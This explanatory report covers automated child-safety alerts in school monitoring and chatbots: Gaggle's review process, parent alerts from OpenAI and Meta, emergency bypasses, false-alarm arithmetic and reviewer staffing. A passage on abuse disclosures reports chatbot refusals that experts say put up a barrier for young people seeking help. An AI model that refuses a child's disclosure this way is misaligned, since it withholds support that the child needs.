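# Human review, parental override and emergency access in automated child-safety alerts

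## From a child's message to an adult's phone: the parts of an alert system

Automated child-safety alerts begin with software that scans what children type into school accounts, chatbots and social platforms, and flags possible signs of suicide, self-harm, abuse or violence. Depending on the system, a person may review the flagged message, and a parent, a school official or the police may be notified. US schools have bought such software for more than a decade, and chatbot companies began to alert parents in 2025. Much of the dispute about these systems is over where in the process a person should be involved, and what happens to a child when the software makes a mistake.

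### The path of one message

Suppose a 14-year-old American types "i can't go on like this" at 11:40 on a Monday night, in a document on her school account. She may be thinking of suicide, frustrated with her chemistry homework, or drafting a story. Her school district pays a company called Gaggle to monitor school accounts, and Gaggle has published enough about its procedure to show roughly what would happen next.

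An alert system first has to capture the child's message. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) explained that districts give it a software connection to students' email, documents, calendars and chats, and that some email passes through the company's own servers. The monitoring is tied to the student's account, so it works at home and at night as well as in class. Its limits are unclear. In one answer in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, Gaggle denies that it monitors web browsers, but in another it lists web activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome among the things it monitors.

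Next, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) may flag the sentence. A flag marks a message, search or file as a possible sign of danger before any person has seen it. A human reviewer then examines the flagged item and decides whether to send an alert, which is a warning to someone outside the system. At Gaggle, one reviewer reads the surrounding text and discards what seems harmless, which should include the girl's sentence if the line above it is a half-balanced equation. A second reviewer examines what remains more closely and rates how serious and how urgent it is.

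If the alert does not end there, someone must choose what to do and whom to tell. Gaggle emails the school's emergency contacts about concerning but non-urgent items and phones them about immediate threats. Each school chooses its contacts, who may include a counselor, a principal or the superintendent. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police for a wellness check, a visit to see whether the child is safe. For districts that buy its after-hours service, Gaggle reports imminent threats at night to the local authorities and notifies the district on the next business day. Depending on one reviewer's rating and her district's contract, the girl's sentence might lead to a talk with a counselor on Tuesday or a visit from officers that night.

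After the classifier and the reviewers have done their work, somebody has to respond to the alert. Gaggle's letter to the senators includes a case that the company chose to show its service at its best. On a Friday evening, the principal of Keene High School received an alert about a student at risk of suicide. The district's student database was down, so the principal, the assistant principal and the chief of police raced to the school for the paper copy of the parents' contact details. They reached the mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills.

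The last step is correction. If the girl was only complaining about chemistry, the alert was a false alarm, meaning that the child was not in danger. Someone should then tell the people who received it and correct the record. After 30 days, Gaggle deletes material it judged harmless. It keeps the record of an incident until the student leaves the district, the district asks for a full deletion or the contract ends, so a false alarm that got past both reviewers can stay on file for years. A missed case, in which a child is in danger but no alert goes out, is even harder to correct because nobody knows there is anything to look into.

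If the girl had typed the same words to ChatGPT, reviewers at OpenAI would have judged the flag, and a parent might have received a text message but not the conversation. Her school would not have been alerted. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes linked accounts, which connect a teenager's account to a parent's and give the parent some settings and alerts. OpenAI can alert a parent in this way only if the accounts are linked.

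Child-protection hotlines use software to advise a professional, not to monitor a child's messages. A teacher or neighbor phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, a program computes a risk score for the family from government records, and a trained call screener decides whether to send an investigator. As in schools and at chatbot companies, there is still a question of whether the person who makes the final decision exercises independent judgment.

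### What a system can do about a flag

From the mildest to the most intrusive, the possible actions are:

1. Show a helpline. The child sees a phone number or a link, and no other person needs to learn anything. Every state law in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis services.
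2. Restrict content. Instagram returns no results for search terms that are clearly about suicide or self-harm and shows sources of help in their place, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026).
3. Withhold a message. In Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* the company advertises that it quarantines explicit content and removes it from the district's servers. Its 2021 letter tells of a man in Michigan who emailed pornographic videos to an 11-year-old in New York; Gaggle's system stopped the emails before they reached her.
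4. Tell a parent or the school.
5. Send the police or an ambulance. In 2025 Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide over posts on Facebook and Instagram, by the count in Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026).

This order reflects how far each action reaches into the child's life, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. If the system withholds an email in which a child asks a teacher for help, help-seeking (a child's attempt to reach a person or service that can help) fails at the third step on the list, possibly without anyone noticing. Mistakes do get harder to undo further down the list. The girl can ignore a helpline number, and an administrator can release a quarantined message, but nobody can take back an alert once a parent has read it.

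### Gates and switches

Companies often reassure parents by saying that a person is involved. The phrase "human in the loop" comes from the study of supervisory control, in which an operator oversees an automatic system such as an autopilot. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gave the operator two jobs: to notice and correct the system's mistakes, and to be someone others can hold to account. Rahwan's examples include a crisis-counseling service in which software classifies incoming messages and shows the results to a counselor, who works with the caller.

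The phrase "human in the loop" has since covered so many arrangements that a parent learns little from it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting them by cause and effect. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. A simple test is whether alerts still go out after the person goes home for the night. If none do, the person was in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "human out of the loop" for a system that acts without direct human input or intervention.

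A reviewer who must click "approve" is in the loop even if the click is pure routine, so the label guarantees that a person acted but not that they reviewed the alert well. A reviewer who has sixty seconds to veto an alert before it goes out automatically is on the loop. Baum and Laux also count an auditor who reads last week's alerts as on the loop, in a delayed form. Because the auditor can only change the settings for future alerts, this gives little protection to a family that has already received a wrong one.

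Each label applies to a single decision, and one system usually makes several. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that waits for the driver's consent before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Meta AI, the chatbot in Meta's apps, also combines different levels of human control. When a teenager mentions suicide, it directs them to helplines during the conversation without human review, but a person reviews the flag before Meta alerts a parent. Instagram's search alerts seem to work differently. Meta said that a parent gets a message after a few searches within a short period, and it mentioned no reviewer. If that description is complete, the same parent can receive both reviewed and unreviewed alerts from Meta.

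Gaggle's two reviewers are not typical of school monitoring either. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that only six reported having a human review team. Usually, the software sends the student's name and the flagged content to school administrators, who are the first people to judge it.

An override is a person's decision that replaces the system's decision or setting, as when a reviewer dismisses a flag or a parent turns off a content filter. An appeal is a request that someone reconsider and correct a decision already made. The girl in the example could in principle appeal, but she could not override anything.

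The power to override an automated decision can exist only formally. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set school grades in 2020. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. The briefing also covers software that only advises, as at the child-protection hotlines. Police in Durham, England, kept the final decision when a program rated suspects' risk of reoffending, but in practice they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS argues that when people accept a result mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person formally makes it.

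### Three uses of an emergency bypass

An emergency bypass is a rule for skipping a normal step when a life may be at risk. People use the idea for three different things, and a good argument for one may not hold for another.

A bypass can send an alert immediately, without human review, because the child might die during the wait for a reviewer. It also sends false alarms as quickly as real ones. Gaggle's published procedure has no bypass, and two people read an item before the police are called.

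A bypass can instead lift a parental restriction. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours, a daily window in which their teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and OpenAI mentions no exception for emergencies. If the girl's quiet hours began at ten, she could not send ChatGPT her sentence at 11:40, so the software could not flag it or show her a helpline. An exception that opened only a page of crisis numbers would do very little harm if it opened by mistake.

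The remaining use is to bypass the parent when the parent can't be reached in time or may be the danger. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which launched its parent alerts, said the company was still working out when it might contact the police or other emergency services, for example when a life is in imminent danger and no parent can be reached. Gaggle's after-hours service applies the same idea to schools by alerting the authorities first and the school later. A mistake here can send police to a child's home before any adult who knows the child has been consulted.

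### Interests that conflict

The risk to a child's life is a reason to send alerts quickly and accept some false alarms. OpenAI and Meta both openly accept this reasoning. OpenAI would rather send an occasional unnecessary alert than stay silent, and Meta alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous.

The same child also has an interest in privacy and in being able to look for help. Children consulted for the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) called digital technology vital to their lives, and one described the internet as a comfort when sad. Experts quoted by The Independent warned that children need privacy to express their feelings in order to develop healthily. Privacy can also support the child's safety. A girl who expects her mother to see every dark sentence she writes may stop writing them, and then the software can't detect her distress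 or alert her mother.

Parents cannot carry out their responsibility if nobody tells them what is happening. Larry Magid, head of the online-safety organization ConnectSafely, holds that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents still need to know when a teenager may be at risk of self-harm. He said this in an endorsement that Meta published with its announcement, but plenty of parents would agree. The argument for telling parents is weaker when the child is afraid of the parent who would be told.

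An alert system also needs people to answer the alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, an ethics researcher who co-wrote a 2023 report on school surveillance for the research institute RAND, told The Independent that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention where there are too few counselors. Meta is similarly concerned that parents may pay less attention if they receive too many notifications. False alarms therefore use up time and attention that adults might have given to other children.

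### How the systems spread

Gaggle began monitoring around 2009 and had about 1,500 school districts as customers by 2021. Other companies monitored public social media. Herold (2019) reported on a 31-year-old comic book artist in Texas who tweeted "I would die for you" about her cats. Software from Social Sentinel flagged the tweet and sent automated alerts to the local school superintendent and the district's chief of police, among others.

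Parent alerts reached chatbots in September 2025, when OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT. Meta announced alerts about Instagram searches in February 2026 and about Meta AI conversations in July. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that by November Google appeared to be building similar alerts for its chatbot. Anthropic instead bars people under 18 from its chatbot Claude and disables accounts that show signs of a younger user, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

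Testing has lagged behind development. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that for most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. Few had built them, and fewer had evaluated them. The evaluations often measured how well the software performed its task rather than whether it made children safer.

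## What gets flagged, and why many flags are wrong

The simplest way to flag a message is to match it against a list of words and phrases. Instagram's search alerts seem to work roughly this way. Meta counts a teenager's searches for terms such as "suicide" and "self-harm", and for phrases that promote either or suggest the teenager wants to hurt themselves. A list is inexpensive, and anyone can see why it produced a flag, but it catches only what its compilers thought to include. A list containing "suicide" would flag a school essay that mentions the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet* but miss the 14-year-old's sentence, "i can't go on like this".

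A language-model classifier needs no exact match because developers train it on labeled examples to score new text in several categories. OpenAI offers one to other developers. According to its documentation, a developer submits text or an image, and the classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, plus a yes-or-no flag. A higher number means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. The category closest to the girl's case is "self-harm/intent", which covers content in which the speaker expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to.

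A classifier's score does not measure the probability that someone is in danger. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war movie scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is correct because the frame shows violence, but nobody is in danger. So a classifier can raise a false alarm even when it labels the content correctly. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that developers may need to recalibrate any rule based on the scores when the model is upgraded.

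Whoever runs the system must choose a threshold, the score at which a text gets flagged. A lower threshold misses fewer children but produces more false alarms. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, faced this trade-off when they audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs most of them. They used a language model to check each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury. Clinicians then read the 276 conversations that the model had flagged at least once and Ash's own classifier had not. They confirmed 45 cases, and the other 231 were false alarms. The clinicians could not keep up, so for 10,000 conversations from December the researchers required three flags out of four. That left 68 to read, of which 35 were confirmed cases and 33 were false alarms. Because the batches came from different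 months, it is unclear whether the stricter threshold missed any real cases that the lower one would have caught.

A low threshold makes more sense when a second check follows. In Ash's classifier, a fast model flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model then discards the flags it judges mistaken. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a research system with one component instructed to classify text as suicidal whenever in doubt. That component's prompt lists "I can't go on" as a warning sign, so it would flag the girl's sentence. It would also flag "I'm nervous about asking someone out".

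### Homework, fiction, jokes and friends

A classifier processes only text, but whether there is danger depends on the person who typed it. An essay on suicide prevention, a murder in a short story and a real threat share much of their vocabulary. The flagged passage alone may not show who is speaking, to whom, or whether they mean it. In a cruder case, a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that a math query containing the word "elimination" had been flagged for self-harm and violence.

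Many examples come from schools. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) spoke to a graduate of Lawrence High School in Kansas who said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes a sophomore in Vancouver, Washington, who had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. An essay on the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends also set off false alarms there.

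Exempting fiction would be risky, since a child may put real distress into a story. Anthropic designed a classifier for its chatbot Claude to flag both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm.

Jokes depend even more on what came before them. Lurye describes a case in which friends of a 13-year-old in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it in the school chat, and officers arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother said that the comment was wrong and stupid but that the context showed it was no threat. The arrest also stemmed partly from a Tennessee law passed that year, which required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

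More context helps reduce both false alarms and missed risks. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of risk. When later messages contained only the code, the safety classifier did not flag them, but the chatbot identified the code and offered crisis resources. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI reports that its changes improved ChatGPT's rate of safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm tests by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether alerts to parents became more accurate.

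### The base-rate arithmetic

Even a classifier that rarely flags safe children will produce mostly false alarms if very few of the children it monitors are in danger. Suppose software monitors 100,000 teenagers for a week, and 50 of them are in acute danger. It correctly flags 45 of those 50 (90%), but it also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,950 (1%). Only 45 of the roughly 1,045 flags are right, so precision (the share of flags that concern a child in danger) is 4.3%.

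In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of children in danger whom the software flags, and *f* the share of other children whom it flags by mistake, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The numbers in the example are round inventions, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| What changes | Flags | Correct flags | Children in danger without a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
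| Nothing | 1,045 | 45 | 5 | 4.3% |
| The software flags all 50 in danger | 1,050 | 50 | 0 | 4.8% |
| It flags only two-thirds of them | 1,033 | 33 | 17 | 3.2% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, not 1% | 145 | 45 | 5 | 31% |
| 500 teenagers are in danger, not 50 | 1,445 | 450 | 50 | 31% |

Catching more of the children in danger matters enormously to those children but barely raises precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision rises much more when fewer safe children are wrongly flagged, or when danger is more common in the group being monitored. In the original example, a flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of danger by about 90. But the chance of danger starts at only 1 in 2,000, so a flag raises it to only about 1 in 23.

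Two-thirds is a realistic figure for the share caught. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI. Wrongly flagging only 1% of teenagers a week is also harder than it sounds, because software usually examines individual messages. If each teenager types 100 messages a week and errors are random, one wrong flag in every 10,000 messages is enough to reach that rate.

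The base rate is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the example's precision rises to 12%. But the estimate covers users of all ages, and a person can show such signs without being in acute danger. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

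Stamatis and colleagues measured the same quantities on real conversations. Clinicians who could not see the software's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and found suicidal thinking or self-injury in six. The language-model judge had flagged all six, plus five of the other 594, so its precision was 55%. Its false-flag rate of 0.8% is close to the one in the example. Its precision was higher almost entirely because the base rate was 1%, 20 times the example's. If the judge worked as well on the 100,000 teenagers, its precision would fall to about 6%. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 54% to 100%, so the study does not show that it catches every case.

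### What the schools' records can tell

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework, according to the Associated Press analysis that Lurye reports. When students in one photography class went to the principal's office over suspected nudity, the software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts. Students with backups could show that the alert was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

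Lawrence's precision of about one-third is not directly comparable with the 4.3% figure, because it covers only the alerts that remained after Gaggle's reviewers had discarded what seemed harmless. The alerts that officials took seriously also may not all have concerned a child in danger. The workload was still heavy. Administrators received nearly 190 alerts in the first weeks, many of them outside school hours, according to the Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has inundated district*.

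In Vancouver, reporters from the AP and The Seattle Times could examine the flagged writing because the district had released it by accident. More than 1,000 of the documents were flagged for possible suicide risk and almost 800 for threats of violence. In the year to October 2024, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly one in ten of those enrolled. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether those students write more dark fiction or more of them were struggling. Bryan and Lurye describe many of the alerts as serious and many as false alarms, but don't give a rate.

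These figures don't measure missed cases, because all of them are based on alerts. If 400 of the Lawrence alerts were justified, they might cover nearly all the students in danger or a tenth of them, and the district's records would look the same. A Vancouver counselor told the reporters that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know about the flags.

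To find missed cases, someone has to examine material that the software did not flag, as the clinicians did with the 600 Ash conversations. They found no conversation in which a person at risk had gone without crisis resources. But when a random sample of *n* contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 600 conversations that is 0.5%, or 500 in a population of 100,000 teenagers, which is ten times the 50 in danger in the example. Showing that the software misses no more than five of those 50 would take a random sample of about 60,000 with no failures, and reviewers would have to read a great deal of private writing by children who had done nothing to attract attention.

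### How sure to be before acting

Whether a precision of 4.3% is a failure depends on what happens to the 1,000 teenagers whom the software flagged by mistake.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged child is in danger, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of failing to act when the danger is real. Acting costs *F* if the child is safe, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Doing nothing costs *M* if the child is in danger, so its average cost is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

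*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense at any probability above 1%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. At the example's 4.3%, acting makes sense if a missed case is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule gives a different threshold for each action, since *F* and *M* both depend on what the system does. *M* is the harm that this particular action would have prevented, which is less than the whole harm to the child. A phone number on a screen prevents less on average than a capable parent who knows what is going on, but it also costs almost nothing when it appears by mistake. Some invented costs show how far apart the thresholds can be:

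| Action | *F* | *M* | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Alert a parent | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4% |
| Send the police | 500 | 3,000 | 14% |

Under these assumptions about harm, a flag that is right 4.3% of the time justifies offering the helpline and alerting a parent, but not calling the police. The result for parents is sensitive to the assumptions. If a false alert to a parent does twice as much harm as assumed, the threshold rises to 4.8% and the alert is no longer justified.

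Some systems tolerate false flags because a mistake does little harm. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer support when nobody needs it than miss someone who does. The user can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it has no consequences for the account. OpenAI and Meta also prefer unnecessary alerts to missed ones when notifying parents, though a mistake there harms the teenager far more. The consequences are especially severe when an alert leads to involuntary hospitalization. Officers in Polk County, Florida, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 such hospitalizations. A lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that a very high number of children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic.

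*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic study of primary care in the United States, which found that safety planning and phone calls were worth their cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which takes more resources, the threshold was 1.7%. Low precision can therefore be acceptable when the response is mild and comes from a clinician. These percentages do not apply to an alert that reveals a teenager's private writing to a parent.

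The rule depends on assumptions that are often false. It requires a real probability rather than a classifier's raw score, and a company can estimate that probability only by following up its flags to learn how many were right. It puts all harms on one scale, although the child bears most of the harm from a false alarm and a company may worry more about being blamed for a missed case. It also treats every flag separately, although a hundred false alarms can leave less attention for the next child who needs it. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes health systems that account for this by choosing a threshold based partly on how many patients their staff can handle.

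The rule is also valid only if acting helps a child who is in danger. If the parent is the source of the danger, an alert may make things worse, and then no probability is high enough to justify sending it to that parent. Finally, the rule allows only two choices, while a real system can first send the case to a reviewer to find out more, which does much less harm than a wrong alert.

### When a child reports abuse

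This arithmetic assumes that the software has a category for the danger, but it may have none for a child whom someone else is hurting. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited 174 categories in 17 published safety frameworks, including classifiers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and several tests of chatbots' safety for children. Going by their definitions, 104 categories describe content that a model should not produce, 25 describe a user's intentions, and 15 describe the user's own situation. The other 30 were too vague to sort or had no published definition.

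Of the 15 categories about the user's situation, ten concern harm from the AI system itself, such as emotional dependency. Two concern privacy, two name no source of harm, and one is OpenAI's category for people who intend to harm themselves. None explicitly covers what Egal and Taskin call passive disclosure, in which a child reveals ongoing harm without asking for help. In their example, a girl who wants help with volcano homework mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Even KORA, a benchmark that more than 30 child-safety experts helped develop, defines its category for domestic harm and neglect by what a chatbot must not say about such homes.

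The audit covers only published definitions, so a company may have a suitable category that it has not published. It also leaves out school monitoring products. In Vancouver, Gaggle's software alerted staff when a student asked a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" That question is direct, but children often disclose abuse in passing, attribute it to a friend, or take it back.

A content filter can do more harm by reacting to a message than by missing it. Its categories describe the content of a message, regardless of who wrote it. OpenAI's classifier has one category for content that depicts violence or physical injury and another for sexual content that includes anyone under 18. Read literally, the second covers both an abuser's message and a 13-year-old's account of what a relative did to her. Both can receive the same flag, and what happens next depends on the operator's rules.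 In its documentation, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it for review, or intervening with the account that submitted it. If the operator chose automatic filtering to stop abusers, the software also blocks the victim's flagged report as a violation. It may block a good reply too, since OpenAI notes that a safety-aware response can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

Egal and Taskin also tried five invented disclosures on six consumer chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 responses contained the open, non-leading follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. When a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognized the harm and refused to help keep the secret. They did much worse when a child mentioned her own situation while talking about something else. The test was small and the two researchers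 scored it themselves, but it suggests that chatbots respond best to disclosures that resemble what filters already screen for.

Standard safety tests can hide the problem, because many of them count a refusal as a safe answer. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other professionals, argues that a refusal may be one more barrier for a young person already reluctant to seek help. Adding a category for abuse would bring back the base-rate problem. Children often complain that a parent yelled at them, and Egal and Taskin warn that a classifier sensitive enough to catch the real disclosures would send thousands of ordinary complaints into child-protection systems that already receive too many referrals.

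## Human review before a parent is told

Companies have a person review flags before alerting parents so that parents get fewer false alarms. But if a 14-year-old who types "i can't go on like this" is in danger, the review delays the alert to her mother, and if the reviewer misjudges the message, her mother gets no alert.

### From flag to text message at ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three reasons the company may notify a parent: a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating that could point to a health problem, and the deactivation of a teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. For self-harm and eating concerns, "specially trained reviewers" evaluate the case before OpenAI sends any alert. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said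 that the reviewers are full-time OpenAI employees and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt.

OpenAI announced the newest alerts, which concern eating, in August 2026 along with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that switches on for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promised to limit what it shares and to focus on moments when offline support may matter most. When Engadget asked which conversations about eating would lead to an alert, OpenAI answered only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could.

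It is less clear whether a person reviews account deactivations before a parent is told. OpenAI says its review process for them "may differ" but does not explain how. Jonas told Engadget that employees review all flagged content before notifying a parent, which seems to include deactivations, but on its help page OpenAI promises this only for self-harm and eating. A parent may therefore learn that OpenAI has deactivated their child's account over violence without knowing whether anyone at the company read the conversation.

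The alert is short. It arrives by email, text message or push notification, names the type of concern, and may add advice or a contact at OpenAI. It never includes the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot provide a transcript afterwards. This protects the girl's privacy, but her mother can check the alert only by asking her, so the reviewer is the last adult who can compare it with what the girl wrote.

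None of this happens unless the accounts are linked. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and either can end the link whenever they like, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. OpenAI did not tell Engadget what, if anything, it does when it flags an unlinked account over eating disorders.

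### Meta, Google and Gaggle

Meta also has people review every flagged Meta AI chat before it alerts a parent, though perhaps only temporarily. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta promises manual review "as we continue to improve our detection", which would let it reduce the review once it trusts the software more. The announcement gives no time limit for an alert and omits who the reviewers are and how many Meta employs. The alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. They began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026.

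Google has disclosed even less, since it has not announced its alerts. Schenck and AssembleDebug found the text of a banner in the code of Google's Android app that would tell children a parent "will be notified if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself". The banner does not mention a reviewer, but a notice this short might leave one out. The code showed only the child's side of the alerts, which Google may never release.

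Alerts that pass Gaggle's two reviewers normally go to school staff, who then decide whether to call the parents. Most of the school monitoring companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined did not report having a human review team.

| Alert | Does a person review it first? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: self-harm or disordered eating | Yes, OpenAI employees | The linked parent |
| ChatGPT: account deactivated over violence | Unclear | The linked parent |
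| Meta AI conversations | Yes, at least for now | A parent who uses Instagram supervision |
| Instagram searches | Meta mentions no reviewer | A parent who uses Instagram supervision |
| Gemini, in preparation | Not disclosed | A parent |
| Gaggle | Yes, two reviewers | School contacts, sometimes the police |

### What reviewers add, and what they cost

In the base-rate example, software that monitored 100,000 teenagers for a week produced 1,045 flags, of which 45 were correct. If reviewers pass on 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, parents receive about 43 correct alerts and 50 false ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, rises from 4.3% without review to 46% with it. But reviewers also wrongly dismiss flags for about two children in danger, in addition to the five whom the software never flagged.

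More generally, if there are *T* true flags and *W* false ones, and reviewers pass on a share *r* of the true flags and a share *q* of the false ones, then

precision after review = *rT* / (*rT* + *qW*).

As with the software's own flags, precision depends mostly on how few false ones get through. The rates in this table are again invented.

| Reviewers | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision | Children in danger without an alert |
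|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on 95% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 43 | 50 | 46% | 7 |
| Alert when in doubt (99% and 20%) | 45 | 200 | 18% | 5 |
| Alert only when sure (80% and 1%) | 36 | 10 | 78% | 14 |
| Two in sequence, each 95% and 5% | 41 | 2 or 3 | 94% | 9 |

Meta's policy of alerting the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous makes its reviewers more like those in the second row. Each week, reviewers in that row reach about two more children in danger than those in the first row, and send false alarms to 150 more families.

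If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, as the last row assumes, there is a strong case for Gaggle's arrangement, especially because the second reviewer has only 93 flags to read. But two people with the same training will often misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials took only about a third of Gaggle's alerts seriously, far below 94%, though some of the gap may be disagreement about what counts as an issue. Reviewers may also pass on false flags because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

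At five minutes a flag, reviewing 1,045 flags takes 87 hours a week, a little more than two full-time jobs. For ten million teenagers with the same rates, it would take about 8,700 hours a week, or 220 full-time jobs, not counting training or breaks. Five minutes may also be too little. An alarming sentence takes seconds to read, but a reviewer may have to read an hour of conversation to tell whether a teenager is writing fiction.

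### Why an hour is short

Meeting a one-hour target depends on how many reviewers are on duty when the flags arrive. In the example, flags average about six an hour over the week. One reviewer can clear 12 an hour, so having one reviewer on duty at all times would usually be enough.

But teenagers spend much of the day at school, so suppose that half of the week's flags arrive between 9 p.m. and midnight. That is about 25 an hour, and a lone reviewer who takes them in order falls 13 further behind each hour. When the girl types her sentence at 11:40, about 34 flags are ahead of hers, and her mother is alerted shortly after 2:30 in the morning. Three reviewers could handle the evening flow, though they would have little to do at noon. The company could also put the most urgent flags first, but then the girl's place in line would depend on the software whose mistakes the reviewers are there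 to catch.

A company with users around the world can even out these peaks, because midnight in Chicago is morning in Berlin. This works only if the reviewers in Berlin understand what teenagers in Chicago write, and fluency in English may not be enough. Reviewers also have to know that "kms" stands for "kill myself" and that teenagers often type it about homework. For a language with few users, the company must either keep a reviewer available all night for what may be only a handful of flags or rely on machine translation, which can lose the tone that separates a joke from a plan.

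Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, told Engadget that teenagers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore talk about distress differently. Torney thinks OpenAI would probably need reviewers across much of the world to meet its target. Jonas said on CNN that the company has the staff to review flagged content and notify parents within the hour.

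Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the figures needed for the calculation. Golin wants to know how many chats the company flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing group, listed other unknowns in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*: how many families have linked accounts, how long notifications take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

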